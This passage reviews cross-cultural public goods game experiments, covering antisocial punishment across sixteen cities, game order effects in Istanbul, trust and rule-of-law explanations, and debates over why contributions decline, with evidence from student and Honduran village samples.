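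The grouping is rough. Greece belongs to the European Union, so Athens could be counted as Western. That would put the Western average slightly below the non-Western average in the ordinary game (8.5 against 8.7 tokens) and shrink the gap with punishment from 5.6 tokens to 3.7. The nine cities in the original non-Western group also differ widely. With punishment, Seoul and Chengdu average 14.3 tokens, close to Bonn and Melbourne, while the other seven average only 9.3. So the difference in contributions with punishment does not cleanly separate WEIRD populations from everyone else.

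Higher contributions do not guarantee higher earnings, because punishment also costs tokens. In Boston, according to Gürdal and colleagues, average earnings per round rose from 25.6 tokens to 27.9 when punishment became possible. In Istanbul they fell from 23.3 to 17.0, although contributions were slightly higher. If nobody had punished, the same contributions would have earned each student about 31 tokens a round in Boston and 24 in Istanbul. Punishment cost each student the difference, roughly 3 tokens a round in Boston and 7 in Istanbul.

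### Punishing people who contribute

Students in every city punished free riders, and the differences in severity between cities were only weakly significant (p = 0.059). In Boston, players spent an average of 0.96 tokens on punishing a partner who had contributed 1 to 10 tokens less than they had, and 2.74 on punishing one who had contributed 11 to 20 less.

Cities differed far more in antisocial punishment, which Herrmann and colleagues define as punishing someone who contributed at least as much as the punisher. It was rarest in Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham and most common in Muscat, Athens and Riyadh. In some cities, players punished people who had matched or exceeded their own contribution as harshly as people who had given less.

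Students in cities with more antisocial punishment contributed less when punishment was possible. The rank correlation was −0.90, where −1 would mean that the two measures put the cities in exactly opposite orders. In cities with more antisocial punishment, contributions also rose less from the first game to the second (−0.76), and free riders who had been fined responded less (−0.87). A student who gives little and gets punished has less reason to give more if high contributors get punished too.

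These correlations alone do not show that antisocial punishment caused the low contributions. Cities where people later punished more antisocially had already contributed less in the first round of the punishment game, before anyone had been punished (rank correlation −0.78). Low contributions could also produce antisocial punishment almost automatically, because the partners of a person who gives nothing have all given at least as much, so any punishment that person assigns counts as antisocial.

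Two results show that the mechanical explanation is insufficient. Herrmann and colleagues compared 273 groups, controlling for each group's initial contributions and how much it punished free riders. Each extra point of average antisocial punishment was associated with contributions 2.2 tokens lower in the later rounds, and 1.3 tokens lower when they compared groups within the same city. *When is Punishment Harmful to Cooperation?* (2018), by Ting Fu and Louis Putterman, examines one kind of antisocial punishment, in which the target gave less than the group average but no less than the punisher. According to its appendix, chances to punish in this way made up 11.8 percent of all chances to punish in the more antisocial cities, against 5.8 percent in the others. But players in the more antisocial cities also took more of those chances, 28.5 percent against 16.5 percent, so opportunity cannot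 be the whole explanation.

Herrmann and colleagues consider revenge a likely reason why people paid to punish contributors. Players didn't know who had punished them, but a free rider could reasonably suspect the high contributors. In seven cities, people clearly engaged in more antisocial punishment after receiving more punishment points in the previous round. The evidence was weak in two other cities, and there was no significant link in the remaining seven. Other possible motives include a wish to come out ahead of one's partners, dislike of people whose generosity makes others look bad, and a belief that everyone should behave alike. Some antisocial punishment may have been meant to increase cooperation. For example, a player who gives 8 tokens and fines a partner who also gave 8 may want both to give more.

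Players who gave more generally received less punishment, although the term "antisocial punishment" can suggest the opposite. Andrews (2024), in *Who punishes?*, reanalysed the data that Herrmann and colleagues made public in 2017 to test how punishment depended on the number of tokens a person gave, regardless of what the punisher gave. In general, each additional token reduced the punishment a person received by 0.05 to 0.10 tokens. There was no significant relationship in Riyadh or Muscat, and giving more did not bring more punishment in any city. Antisocial punishment therefore seems to have weakened the reward for contributing, and perhaps removed it in a couple of places, without making free riding the safer choice.

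### One-shot games in Russia and Switzerland

In *Reciprocity, culture and human cooperation*, Gächter and Herrmann (2009) had about 600 students in four cities, two in Russia and two in Switzerland, play one-shot games with and without punishment. Behaviour was similar in the two cities of each country but differed greatly between the countries. The Swiss cooperated more and directed their punishment at free riders, while antisocial punishment was considerable in Russia. Because a one-shot game leaves no earlier punishment to avenge, revenge cannot explain all antisocial punishment, though players might still punish a partner they expect to punish them.

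Punishment slightly raised contributions in both Swiss samples and left them unchanged in both Russian ones. The Swiss effect was much smaller than in repeated games, probably because a punished player in a one-shot game has no later round to contribute more in. The difference between the two countries is still useful evidence, because the players did not share ten rounds of history in which small initial differences could grow.

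One-shot games without punishment can also show national differences. Weber, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *The Behavioral Mechanisms of Voluntary Cooperation across Culturally Diverse Societies*, found more cooperation in the United States and the United Kingdom than in Morocco and Turkey. This fits the sixteen-city data, in which Boston started the ordinary game about 4 tokens above Istanbul. It is easy to read too much into the nearly equal averages of 8.7 and 8.5, because the cities on each side differ widely. Comparing Boston with Istanbul would suggest that Westerners contribute more in the ordinary game, while comparing Melbourne with Minsk would suggest that they contribute less.

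### Does the order of the games matter?

Students in the sixteen cities played the game with punishment only after ten rounds without it. By then, those in most cities had seen one another's contributions fall. If that experience discouraged people more in some cities, punishment would look less effective there than it is.

CORE Econ's *Collecting and analysing data from experiments Solutions*, the answer key to the exercise mentioned above, calls an effect of this kind unlikely because average first-round contributions across the sixteen cities were nearly the same in both games (10.58 and 10.64 tokens). But the average hides opposite changes in individual cities. Between the first round of the ordinary game and the first round with punishment, contributions rose from 13.0 to 16.0 tokens in Boston and fell from 8.9 to 6.5 in Istanbul.

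In November 2015, Gürdal and colleagues recruited 120 students to test the effect at Boğaziçi University in Istanbul, where the original Turkish participants had also studied. Half played only the ordinary game and half played only the game with punishment, using a Turkish translation of the original screens. Their results, shown below, differed from those of the first Istanbul sample.

| Sample | First round, without punishment | First round, with punishment | All rounds, without punishment | All rounds, with punishment |
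|---|---|---|---|---|
| Istanbul, both games in sequence (2008 article) | 8.9 | 6.5 | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Istanbul, one game per student (2015) | 8.9 | 9.1 | 6.1 | 10.9 |
| Boston, both games in sequence | 13.0 | 16.0 | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen, both games in sequence | 14.1 | 15.4 | 11.5 | 17.7 |

The new sample contributed about 9 tokens at the start of both games. With punishment, contributions rose to about 12 by the last round. The difference between the two games over all rounds was significant (p = 0.019), unlike in the original sample (p = 0.326). It would therefore have been wrong to conclude that punishment does not raise contributions in Istanbul, or at least that conclusion would have depended on what the students had done just before.

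The new groups also varied widely. Groups that began the punishment game by contributing more than about 44 percent of their endowment were all contributing at least 61 percent by the end, while those that started lower mostly stayed lower. Gürdal and colleagues estimated simple rules for how players respond to their partners' contributions and to punishment, then ran simulations starting only from the real first-round contributions. For most groups, the simulated path resembled the real one. In the original experiment, 7 of 16 Istanbul groups had begun the punishment game below 25 percent of the endowment, compared with 2 of 15 in the new one. If early contributions matter this much, a discouraging first game could keep contributions low throughout the second.

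The two Istanbul samples differed in more than the order of the games. The sessions were years apart, and the new ones averaged 12 students, compared with 21 in the old ones. With only 15 or 16 groups in each sample, chance could also account for part of the gap between 7.1 and 10.9. A cleaner test would randomly assign students, in the same weeks, to play the punishment game first or second.

The order also does not explain why Istanbul differs from Boston or Copenhagen, where students contributed far more after the same ten rounds without punishment. Even without that experience, the new Istanbul sample contributed about 7 tokens less than students in either city. Punishment still reduced average earnings, which were 19.4 tokens with it and 23.6 without it.

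Gürdal and colleagues argue that their result probably extends to Athens, Dnipropetrovsk, Samara, Minsk, Riyadh and Muscat, which they judge most similar to Istanbul in location, wealth and culture. In these cities, as in Istanbul, groups that contributed little at the start of the punishment game tended to contribute little at the end. This is suggestive, but nobody has shown that an earlier unpunished game caused the low starts there. The Western seven cities averaged 16.0 tokens and the nine non-Western cities 10.4. If all seven cities in the Istanbul group would have gained the same 3.8 tokens as Istanbul, the non-Western average would be 13.4, which would close about half the gap.

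### Civic norms, the rule of law and trust

Herrmann and colleagues looked for features of the wider society that might explain antisocial punishment. The first was the strength of a country's norms of civic cooperation, which they measured using the World Values Survey, a survey of beliefs among representative samples in many countries. Respondents rated how justifiable it is to evade taxes, claim benefits dishonestly and dodge fares on public transport, and stronger condemnation counted as stronger norms. The second was the rule of law, measured by an index that combines indicators of crime, the courts, the police and contract enforcement.

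Students from countries with stronger civic norms punished free riders more and contributors less. Students from countries with a stronger rule of law also punished contributors less, but the rule-of-law index did not significantly predict how much they punished free riders. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that people who trust the courts and police may see private revenge as unacceptable. If so, informal punishment works best in countries where formal enforcement works well, and it would be a poor substitute where the state is weak.

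The evidence for these links is limited because it comes from only fifteen countries. The regressions use thousands of punishment decisions, but each country has just one score for civic norms and one for the rule of law. Herrmann and colleagues allowed for similarities among players in the same group, but not among all the groups from one country, so the results probably look more certain than they are. Wealth, democracy and much else also vary with the rule of law.

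Balliet and Van Lange (2013), in *Trust, Punishment, and Cooperation*, examined a different explanation, the level of trust in a society. They combined 83 results from punishment experiments in 18 countries, with 7,361 participants, to test two competing predictions. Punishment might increase cooperation most where trust is low, because distrustful people contribute only if they expect free riders to be punished. Or it might increase cooperation most where trust is high, because people there can count on one another to punish free riders, and those punished may feel guilty instead of angry.

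Balliet and Van Lange measured trust by the share of people who agree that most people can be trusted, estimated for 21-year-olds to match the students. They measured the effect of punishment as the difference between average contributions with and without it, divided by the standard deviation. Across all countries the effect was 0.77, or 0.57 after a correction for unpublished studies with weak results. It was larger in countries with more trust, even after they controlled for the number of rounds, whether groups stayed together, and national wealth. Trust alone explained 11 percent of the variation between results.

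Several countries do not fit the pattern. Saudi Arabia had a higher trust score than Australia or South Korea, yet punishment had no positive effect in Riyadh and a very large one in Melbourne and Seoul. Turkey had the strongest civic norms of all the countries with data, but Istanbul had low contributions and a fair amount of antisocial punishment, which is hard to reconcile with Herrmann and colleagues' explanation.

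The meta-analysis is also a less independent check than its number of studies suggests, because for ten of the eighteen countries the only result came from the sixteen-city experiment. Any effect of the order of the games in that experiment therefore carries over into the meta-analysis. Six of the seven results behind Russia's average effect of 0.03 came from one-shot games, which give players no chance to respond to punishment. The seventh, from the repeated game in Samara, was 0.39. Balliet and Van Lange adjusted for such differences in their main analysis, but not in the simple country averages.

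A rough check is to count each country once and compare its trust score with its average effect. The figures Balliet and Van Lange list give a correlation of about 0.41, which, with only eighteen countries, is not significant at the usual level (p ≈ 0.09). Trust remains a reasonable candidate explanation, but the data can't separate it well from wealth and strong markets, because high-trust countries tend to have both.

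### How much of the variation is cultural?

Contributions can differ more between two students in the same city than between the averages of two cities. Gächter and colleagues therefore used an analysis of variance to estimate how much of the variation comes from culture, from the group a student happened to join, and from the individual. Using maps of values based on the World Values Survey and other measures, they sorted the cities into six cultural regions: English-speaking, Protestant European, Orthodox or ex-Communist, Confucian, Southern European and Arabic-speaking.

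| Source of variation | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural region | 3.9% | 21.3% |
| Group within a region | 29.3% | 35.4% |
| Individual within a group | 16.0% | 12.7% |
| Round of the game | 7.4% | 1.6% |
| Unexplained | 43.4% | 28.9% |

Without punishment, differences between groups explained more than seven times as much of the variation in contributions as cultural region did. People respond to their partners, so a group that happens to start with two or three generous members can behave very differently from another group in the same laboratory. With punishment, the share explained by cultural region rose more than fivefold.

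The 3.9 percent explained by cultural region is small but probably not due to chance. When Gächter and colleagues ran the same analysis on randomly generated contributions, cultural region explained only about 0.04 percent on average. But differences between individuals accounted for 7.5 percent of the variation in the random data, so nearly half of the 16.0 percent they accounted for in the ordinary game could appear even if people did not differ consistently.

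The regional averages also show why the West does not stand out in the ordinary game. Protestant Europe averaged 10.1 tokens and the English-speaking cities only 7.3, with the ex-Communist cities (10.0), the Arabic-speaking cities (8.9) and the Confucian cities (7.9) in between. Only Southern Europe (Athens and Istanbul) was lower, at 5.8. When punishment was possible, the average rose to 16.4 in Protestant Europe, 15.9 in the English-speaking cities and 6.5 in Southern Europe, but fell to 8.5 in the Arabic-speaking cities.

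Gächter and colleagues regard the similarity of cities within a region as further evidence of cultural influence. In the ordinary game, they found no significant difference within any region at the 5 percent level. But a non-significant difference is weak evidence of similarity when the samples are small. Melbourne, with ten groups, averaged 4.9 tokens, and Boston, with fourteen, averaged 9.3. That gap of 4.4 tokens is larger than the gap between any two regions except Protestant Europe and Southern Europe, which differ by about the same amount. In the game with punishment, there were significant differences among the English-speaking cities and among the Protestant European ones.

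The analysis has no separate category for cities, so differences between Boston and Melbourne count as differences between groups. Some of the variation that seems to come from which partners a person happened to get may therefore come from the city, university or country. Drawing the regions differently would change the figures too. Gächter and colleagues paired Greece with Turkey because the two countries had similar scores on a set of cultural dimensions, but they have different languages and main religions.

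### One university in each city

The students in Boston and Athens were similar and played by identical rules, so their very different responses to punishment probably have something to do with what they had learned or come to expect before they entered the laboratory. The experiment also shows that punishment, which has repeatedly raised contributions among American and Western European students, does not always do so among students elsewhere. A few good samples are enough to refute the claim that punishment raises contributions everywhere, even if those samples don't represent their countries.

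Estimating how much Greeks or Omanis contribute is harder. Students at one university may differ from those at another because of admission rules, the subjects they study, or the way the laboratory recruits. CORE Econ notes that students who need money or are curious about research are more likely to volunteer. Switzerland was the only country with two cities in the study, and it is reassuring that Zurich and St Gallen differed by less than a token in each game. It is unknown whether cities in larger or more divided countries would be as similar.

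Small samples add to the uncertainty. In the English-speaking cities, group averages in a typical round of the ordinary game had a standard deviation of about 6 tokens, so an average over ten groups, as in Melbourne, has a standard error of nearly 2 tokens in a single round. Repeating the experiment could easily move a city several places up or down the table, so the order of neighbouring cities is weak evidence of a real difference between them.

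Students are also less typical of the population in some countries than in others. Undergraduates from comfortable families may resemble one another across borders more than their compatriots do, so the study could understate the differences between societies. It could also overstate them if universities select different kinds of people in different countries. Other adults do not always play as students do.

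The experiment measures cooperation only among anonymous strangers. Herrmann and colleagues point out that where people cooperate mainly within close networks, players may have seen their partners as outsiders and reacted more angrily to being punished by them. They found more antisocial punishment in countries that score higher on collectivism, which is consistent with this explanation. Students in Muscat or Athens who punished strangers for contributing might treat relatives, neighbours or classmates differently, but the experiment did not test this.

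## Whether contributions decline everywhere

Most of the evidence that contributions fall over repeated rounds of the public goods game comes from students in rich Western countries, though economists often treat the fall as an established fact. The sixteen-city experiment offers the best evidence on whether contributions also fall elsewhere under identical rules. Only its first ten rounds, which students played without punishment, are relevant here.

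### The fall in sixteen cities

Contributions fell much more in some cities than in others. The table below compares first-round contributions in six cities with the average over the other nine rounds, in tokens out of 20. The later average is each city's ten-round total minus its first-round contribution, divided by nine.

| City | Round 1 | Average of rounds 2 to 10 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
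| Boston | 13.0 | 8.9 | −4.1 |
| Istanbul | 8.9 | 5.0 | −3.9 |
| Copenhagen | 14.1 | 11.2 | −2.9 |
| Minsk | 12.8 | 10.3 | −2.5 |
| Chengdu | about 10 | 7.8 | −2.2 |
| Dnipropetrovsk | 11.0 | 10.6 | −0.4 |

The timing of the decline differed too. CORE Econ's *Collecting and analysing data from experiments Working in Python* lists the average contribution in each round. In Minsk, students gave 12.8 tokens in round one and still gave 11.8 in round five, but only 6.9 in round ten. An experimenter who had stopped after five rounds would have reported nearly stable cooperation there. In Dnipropetrovsk, contributions first rose to 12.6 tokens and then fell to 8.7. They ended 21 percent below their starting level, compared with 46 percent in Minsk. Melbourne had one of the steepest falls, with students starting near the bottom of the range, at roughly 8 tokens, and ending below 2.

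Herrmann and colleagues write that contributions dwindled "almost everywhere", while the CORE Econ textbook omits "almost". Both can be right, because a city's average can fall from start to end without the fall being statistically reliable. Dnipropetrovsk is an obvious possible exception. CORE Econ also names Muscat, Riyadh and Athens as cities where contributions were still high at the end, although Athens averaged only 6.4 tokens over the ten rounds, so "high" there must be relative to the city's own average. Each of these four cities had 11 to 13 groups, too few to distinguish a weak fall from none.

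None of the four is among the seven Western European and English-speaking cities. But contributions fell by a larger share of their first-round level in Istanbul than in Boston or Copenhagen, so the decline doesn't seem to be mainly a Western habit. In these data, contributions tend to fall among students in very different countries, though at very different speeds. To judge whether the fall should also appear outside universities, we need to know what causes it.

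### Matching others, or giving a little less

Suppose three players each give exactly what their partners gave on average in the previous round, and the fourth always gives nothing. The three start at 12 tokens. Each of them sees partners who gave 12, 12 and 0, an average of 8, and so gives 8 in round two. In general, a matching player who gave *c* tokens sees an average of (*c* + *c* + 0) ÷ 3, or two thirds of *c*. Contributions fall by a third every round:

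12 → 8 → 5.3 → 3.6 → 2.4 → 1.6 → 1.1 → 0.7 → 0.5 → 0.3

Without the free rider, four such players would keep giving 12 tokens every round. One selfish player in a group of four is therefore enough to end cooperation among willing cooperators.

Real contributions fall more slowly than those in the example. By round ten, the matching players in the example contribute 97 percent less than they did at the start, about twice the decline in Minsk. Some real groups have no consistent free rider, and real players don't revise their expectations so abruptly.

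Contributions can also decline in a group without any free riders. If each of four players starts by giving 12 tokens and then gives 90 percent of the others' average contribution in the previous round, each player's contribution falls to 4.6 tokens by round ten. Fischbacher and Gächter argue that this kind of imperfect matching is the main cause of the decline.

A test of the idea with 140 students in Zurich used the same group size, endowment and return as in the sixteen cities. Each student filled in a table stating how much they would give for each whole-number average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20 tokens. To make the answers count, the computer picked one member of each group at random and used that person's table to set their contribution, based on what the other three had chosen to give.

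In these tables, 55 percent of students gave more as others gave more, and 23 percent gave nothing whatever the others did. Another 12 percent gave more up to some point and then less again, and the remaining 10 percent fitted none of these patterns. Averaged over all students, the tables come close to a straight line:

own contribution = 0.956 + 0.425 × average contribution of the others

If the others give 12 tokens, the average student is willing to give about 6.

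The same students played ten ordinary rounds in groups that the computer reshuffled each time. In every round they guessed, for a small reward, what the others would give. Contributions started at about 8 tokens and fell by 0.64 per round. Students updated their guesses gradually, with a weight of about 0.57 on their previous guess and 0.42 on the contributions they had just seen from others.

Fischbacher and Gächter then used simulations to separate the effects of expectations and preferences. Simulated players who updated their expectations like the real students, but always gave exactly what they expected from others, kept giving about 8 tokens. Growing pessimism therefore could not have started the decline. When the simulated players also used the real students' tables, contributions fell almost exactly as they had in the laboratory. Giving every simulated player the same average table,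 which removed the free riders, made little difference to the speed of the decline until the last few rounds.

The close fit is a little less impressive than it looks, because Fischbacher and Gächter estimated the simulations' rules from the same students' decisions. The tables also predicted individual behaviour only moderately well. The correlation between how strongly students responded to others' contributions in their tables and how strongly they did so in the ten rounds was 0.39.

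### Learning what pays

A rival explanation is that players are unsure at first how to earn the most, so they contribute a middling amount and then give less as they see what happens to their earnings. This would produce a decline without any concern for fairness or disappointment. Burton-Chellew and West (2021), in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, tested this idea by asking where such learning should be easy.

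Each token given costs the player 1 − *m*, where *m* is again the return per token, but the player's earnings also change with what the partners give, and that can hide the loss. Burton-Chellew and West therefore calculated how much of the possible range of a player's earnings depends on the player's own choice, which they call influence:

influence = (1 − *m*) ÷ [(1 − *m*) + *m* × (*n* − 1)]

With four players and a return of 0.4, influence is 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 1.2), or one third. With twelve players and the same return, it is 12 percent. If people learn from their own earnings, contributions should fall faster in smaller groups and when the return is lower, because influence is greater in both cases.

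Burton-Chellew and West collected 237 versions of the game from 129 studies with 17,940 participants. On average, players began by giving 49 percent of their endowment and gave 2.4 percentage points less each round. Contributions fell faster when players had more influence over their own payoffs. In the Arizona experiment of 1984, contributions likewise fell steeply when players got back 0.3 of each unit they gave, and hardly fell when they got back 0.75.

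A higher return also means each token does more good for the group, so people who care about the group have more reason to keep giving. Burton-Chellew and West tried several models in which players responded to fairness or the benefit to others, and none fitted the rates of decline as well as influence did. Because their data were averages for whole experiments, this is indirect evidence about what individual players were thinking.

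They also ran an experiment in Oxford in which kindness could not motivate contributions, because the 216 participants did not know that they were playing a public goods game or that other people's coins affected their own earnings. Participants put virtual coins into a "black box" and saw how many came out. In groups of three with a return of 0.4, where influence was 43 percent, contributions fell from 46 to 15 percent of the endowment over 16 rounds. In two other versions, with influence of 11 and 12 percent, contributions ended just above half of the endowment. Trial and error can therefore produce the familiar decline, at least when people can see clearly enough how their own choices affect their earnings. But players in ordinary public goods games receive instructions that explain the payoffs, so they may rely on trial and error much less.

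*The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games* adds that people still learned to earn more when their partners were computers choosing at random. These players can't have been imitating partners who were also learning.

Confusion could also explain why players give less than everything in games where the return is above 1, even though selfish and generous players alike should give everything. In ten such experiments, with 255 participants in all, players began by giving only 66 percent on average. Their contributions then rose faster where influence was greater.

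Every group in all sixteen cities had four members and a return of 0.4, so influence was always one third. Influence therefore can't explain why contributions fell below 2 tokens in Melbourne but stayed at 8.7 in Dnipropetrovsk. Students in the two cities may have differed in how well they understood the instructions or in how they learned. Burton-Chellew and West suggest that people in some cultures may learn more by copying others than from their own earnings, though they did not study cultural differences. They also warn that stable contributions may mean either that people are following a norm or that they are struggling to work out what pays. The small fall in Dnipropetrovsk is therefore weak evidence that its students had a stronger norm of cooperation.

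### Showing players less

In most repeated games, players see both what the others gave and what they earned themselves, so it is difficult to know which they react to. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, separated the two by varying only what each group saw after each round. They recruited 616 participants, mostly students, at the University of Lausanne and put them in 154 fixed groups of four for nine rounds, with a return of 0.4.

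| Information after each round | Groups | Fall per round (percentage points) | Groups with a significant downward trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 1.0 | 24% |
| Others' contributions | 53 | 1.9 | 36% |
| Own earnings | 40 | 3.6 | 70% |
| Both | 40 | 3.4 | 65% |

Average contributions fell from 49 to 18 percent of the endowment among players who saw only their own earnings, and from 47 to 29 percent among those who saw only the others' contributions. The difference in the rate of decline was statistically significant (p = 0.002).

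Players who saw only their own earnings might still have been reacting to free riders, because anyone who knows the rules can work out their partners' total contribution from their own earnings. Burton-Chellew and Guérin answer this objection by comparing groups that saw only their partners' contributions with groups that also saw their own earnings. Seeing earnings as well should not have affected players who fully understood the game, since they could calculate them from the contributions. Yet contributions fell 1.5 points per round faster in the groups that saw both (p = 0.007).

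The experiment is weaker evidence that people ignore what others give. Contributions fell 0.9 points per round faster among players who saw only the others' contributions than among those who saw nothing. This difference was not significant (p = 0.197), but only 21 groups saw nothing. The margin of error allows for a true difference of about 2 points per round, enough to account for the entire fall in the groups that saw others' contributions. Seeing their own earnings could also make cooperative people more aware of how much they lose to others' free riding, although Burton-Chellew and Guérin did not test this.

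Before the main game, the Lausanne students made one decision with computers as partners. They knew that the computers chose at random and that no other participant would gain or lose. Even so, 82 percent contributed something, and the average contribution was 41 percent of the endowment, not far below the 47 to 49 percent that students gave in the first round with people. After the main game, contributions to computers fell to between 27 and 35 percent, and they fell most among students who had seen their earnings.

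Burton-Chellew and Guérin also asked whether a player who wants to earn the most in a single round should consider what the others give. Only 25 percent correctly answered no, while 53 percent said yes. The researchers point out that the answers split much like the types in the contribution tables, with about as many people saying yes as there were conditional cooperators in Zurich. They think many supposed conditional cooperators are selfish people who wrongly believe that the profitable choice depends on what others do.

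### Where the two sides disagree

Researchers who emphasise conditional cooperation have replies to the charge of confusion. In Zurich, every participant had to answer ten questions about the payoffs correctly before anyone could start. Half of the sessions put the contribution tables before the ten rounds and half put them after. The two sets of tables were very similar, although people who filled them in afterwards should have been more selfish if experience had taught them that giving doesn't pay. Fourteen students entered zero on every line in the sessions with the tables first, and 18 did in the sessions with the tables last.

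Fischbacher and Gächter also cite Andreoni's finding that contributions recovered when he restarted the game. Players who had learned that free riding pays should have kept free riding. A supporter of the learning explanation could answer that a restart may lead players to suspect that the game has changed. Burton-Chellew and West mention this possibility when they discuss people who had taken part in earlier experiments.

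More recent work makes it less likely that the contribution tables show fixed preferences. In *The stability of conditional cooperation*, Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral (2020) argue that changing beliefs alone can't explain the decline. According to Burton-Chellew and Guérin, Andreozzi and colleagues found that the preference for conditional cooperation itself weakens with experience. This conflicts with the similar tables in Zurich and fits a learning explanation better, though people might also become less willing to match others after being let down.

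Burton-Chellew, Nax and West (2015), in *Payoff-based learning explains the decline in cooperation in public goods games*, compared rules for how individuals adjust their contributions. A rule in which individuals seek a higher personal income fitted best, and conditional cooperation disappeared when the consequences of cooperating were made clearer to players.

The experiments with computers are the hardest for the conditional-cooperation side to explain. The decline in giving to computers after nine rounds suggests that many players had learned something about the payoffs, even if some of that giving came from a habit of cooperation. This doesn't mean everyone is selfish. When Burton-Chellew and Guérin asked 568 of their participants about their motives in the rounds with people, 54 percent chose making as much money as possible for themselves and 6 percent chose making more than others.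 Another 28 percent said they wanted to avoid unequal outcomes, and 12 percent wanted the group to earn the most even at their own expense. A random group of four from such a population would usually include people with different motives.

The evidence suggests that contributions decline both because people learn that giving less pays more and because others give less than they expected, with learning playing a bigger part than the early literature allowed. A steeper decline in one country may therefore reflect faster learning, due to schooling or familiarity with such tasks, or it may reflect what people there expect of strangers and how closely they match others' contributions.

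### Conditional cooperation in other countries

Several teams have given the contribution tables to students outside Switzerland. In a 2008 study, Martin Kocher and colleagues found conditional cooperators in the United States, Austria and Japan, but considerably more in the United States than in the other two countries. Benedikt Herrmann and Christian Thöni gave the tables to 160 students at four Russian universities. The share of conditional cooperators was similar to that in Switzerland and varied little between the universities.

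These tables measure what people would do if they knew what others gave. In an ordinary first round people have to guess, so two populations with identical tables can still contribute different amounts if their guesses differ. On the average Zurich table, a student who expects the others to give 14 tokens gives 6.9, and one who expects 8 gives 4.4. Someone who saw only their contributions might conclude that the first student was more generous.

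The four-country study by Weber and colleagues separated the two influences by measuring both the tables and the students' expectations. The tables were similar in all four countries. Moroccan and Turkish students contributed less than American and British students mainly because they expected others to contribute less. This makes it hard to attribute the lower contributions to a weaker willingness to cooperate.

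All of those games were one-shot, so they show where contributions start but not how they change. If countries differed only in their players' expectations, the differences in contributions should shrink as players see what others contribute. We can estimate how quickly by combining the average Zurich table with the rules that Fischbacher and Gächter estimated for updating expectations and choosing contributions. By round ten, the gap in contributions between two populations that began with different expectations would shrink by about two thirds.

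Average contributions in the sixteen cities did not converge. They were about 6 tokens apart in the first round and about 8 tokens apart in the last. Some of that spread could be due to chance, because the samples were small. Groups in the sixteen cities also kept the same members, unlike those in Zurich, so an early difference could last longer. Even so, expectations about strangers probably explain differences in first-round contributions better than differences in the later decline.

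The yes-or-no game with Mapuche farmers suggested that conditional cooperation is not confined to students. But nobody has shown that these farmers only partly match others' contributions, or that they would revise their expectations each round as the Zurich students did. To find out, researchers need to run repeated games with people outside universities.

### Ten rounds in Honduran villages

*Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu, 2025) reports the largest such experiment described here, conducted between June 2022 and June 2023 with 2,591 adults from 134 isolated villages in the department of Copán in western Honduras. They played in fixed groups of five people from the same village. In each of ten rounds, every player had 12 lempiras, and the experimenters doubled the common fund before dividing it, so each lempira contributed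 returned 0.4 lempiras to every member of the group. Players made their choices privately on tablets and did not know which of their neighbours were in their group.

The stakes were high by local standards. Players took home between 98 and 290 lempiras, while a typical cash income was about 50 lempiras a day. Unlike players in most student experiments, they were not told how many rounds there would be, so they could not plan to stop contributing in the last one.

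Average contributions fell from just over 7 lempiras to about 6, or from roughly 60 percent of the endowment to 50. They fell by about 1 percentage point per round, less than half the average rate in the 237 games. The number of players who gave nothing rose from 165 to 224, still only 9 percent of the total, while the number who gave everything hardly changed. Most of the decline came from players who moved from fairly high contributions to low ones.

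Villagers' contributions thus decline too, but only mildly. Several features of the design could have slowed the decline. Players didn't know how many rounds there would be, which removed the temptation to free ride as the end approached. Their influence over their own earnings was 27 percent, compared with 33 percent in the sixteen cities, which would make learning slightly harder. They also knew that their partners came from their own village, and people may treat anonymous neighbours better than anonymous strangers. Without a student sample playing by the same rules, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the people and how much from the game.

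The average hides a split between players. Papamichalis and colleagues fitted a statistical model with two states, one in which people gave about 4 lempiras on average and one in which they gave about 9. Players rarely moved between them. From one round to the next, the estimated chance of staying was 99 percent in the low state and 97 percent in the high state. The raw numbers also show how much early behaviour mattered:

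| First round | Players | Gave 6 lempiras or more in round ten |
|---|---|---|
| 6 lempiras or more | 1,527 | 1,055 (69%) |
| Less than 6 lempiras | 1,064 | 195 (18%) |

Papamichalis and colleagues conclude that groups settle into lasting high or low contributions, and that a village is likely to end up with high contributions if about 60 percent of its players initially contribute more than 5.75 lempiras. They see this as a tipping point, where early cooperation encourages more cooperation and a shortage of early cooperators keeps contributions low. If so, small initial differences could lead otherwise identical villages to very different levels of cooperation.

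The figures also fit a simpler account, in which villagers differ in how much they like to give but do not influence each other. The two paths describe individual players, and these differences alone would keep the paths separate. If every villager followed the odds in the table above regardless of what the others did, about 62 percent of a village's players would have to start high for half to end high. That is almost exactly the reported threshold, so a threshold near 60 percent is not evidence that villagers influence each other.

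Another of their results fits a tipping point poorly. On average, players who gave less than 5.75 lempiras gave more in the next round, and players who gave more than that gave less, so contributions moved towards the middle. If 5.75 lempiras were a tipping point, low contributors would have given even less and high contributors even more.

More direct tests of whether players respond to their partners give mixed results. In one regression, the rest of the group's contributions in the previous round had almost no effect on a player's own. With a different method, which uses partners' contributions from two rounds earlier to try to separate cause from coincidence, a player gave about one lempira more for each additional lempira that partners had given on average. Papamichalis and colleagues trust the second estimate more. If it is right, the villagers responded to each other even more strongly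 than the Zurich students said they would, and conditional cooperation extends well beyond universities. But because the result depends so much on the method, the study gives stronger evidence that individuals differ persistently than that groups move toward or away from cooperation.

The players also saw the group's result and their own earnings after each round, so the experiment can't separate the effects of disappointment from those of learning. A version of the Lausanne experiment in these villages, with some groups seeing only earnings and others only contributions, would be much more informative.

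### Few repeated games outside universities

Experiments like the Honduran one are rare. Burton-Chellew and West collected roughly 130 studies of repeated games published up to 2017, and only four of them took the laboratory game into the field. Papamichalis and colleagues mention other large projects in African villages and cooperatives, but those in Uganda and Rwanda focused on monitors who could punish and on communication. Both can change the trend, so these games are a poor guide to what happens when people can only choose how much to give.

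There is even less evidence for small-scale societies. The five described earlier played only one-shot games, apart from an extra public round among the Machiguenga, which does not measure a trend because it changed the conditions. The Honduran villagers resemble people in such societies in some ways, since they live in small rural communities and know many of their neighbours, but they also earn cash, and most have been to school.

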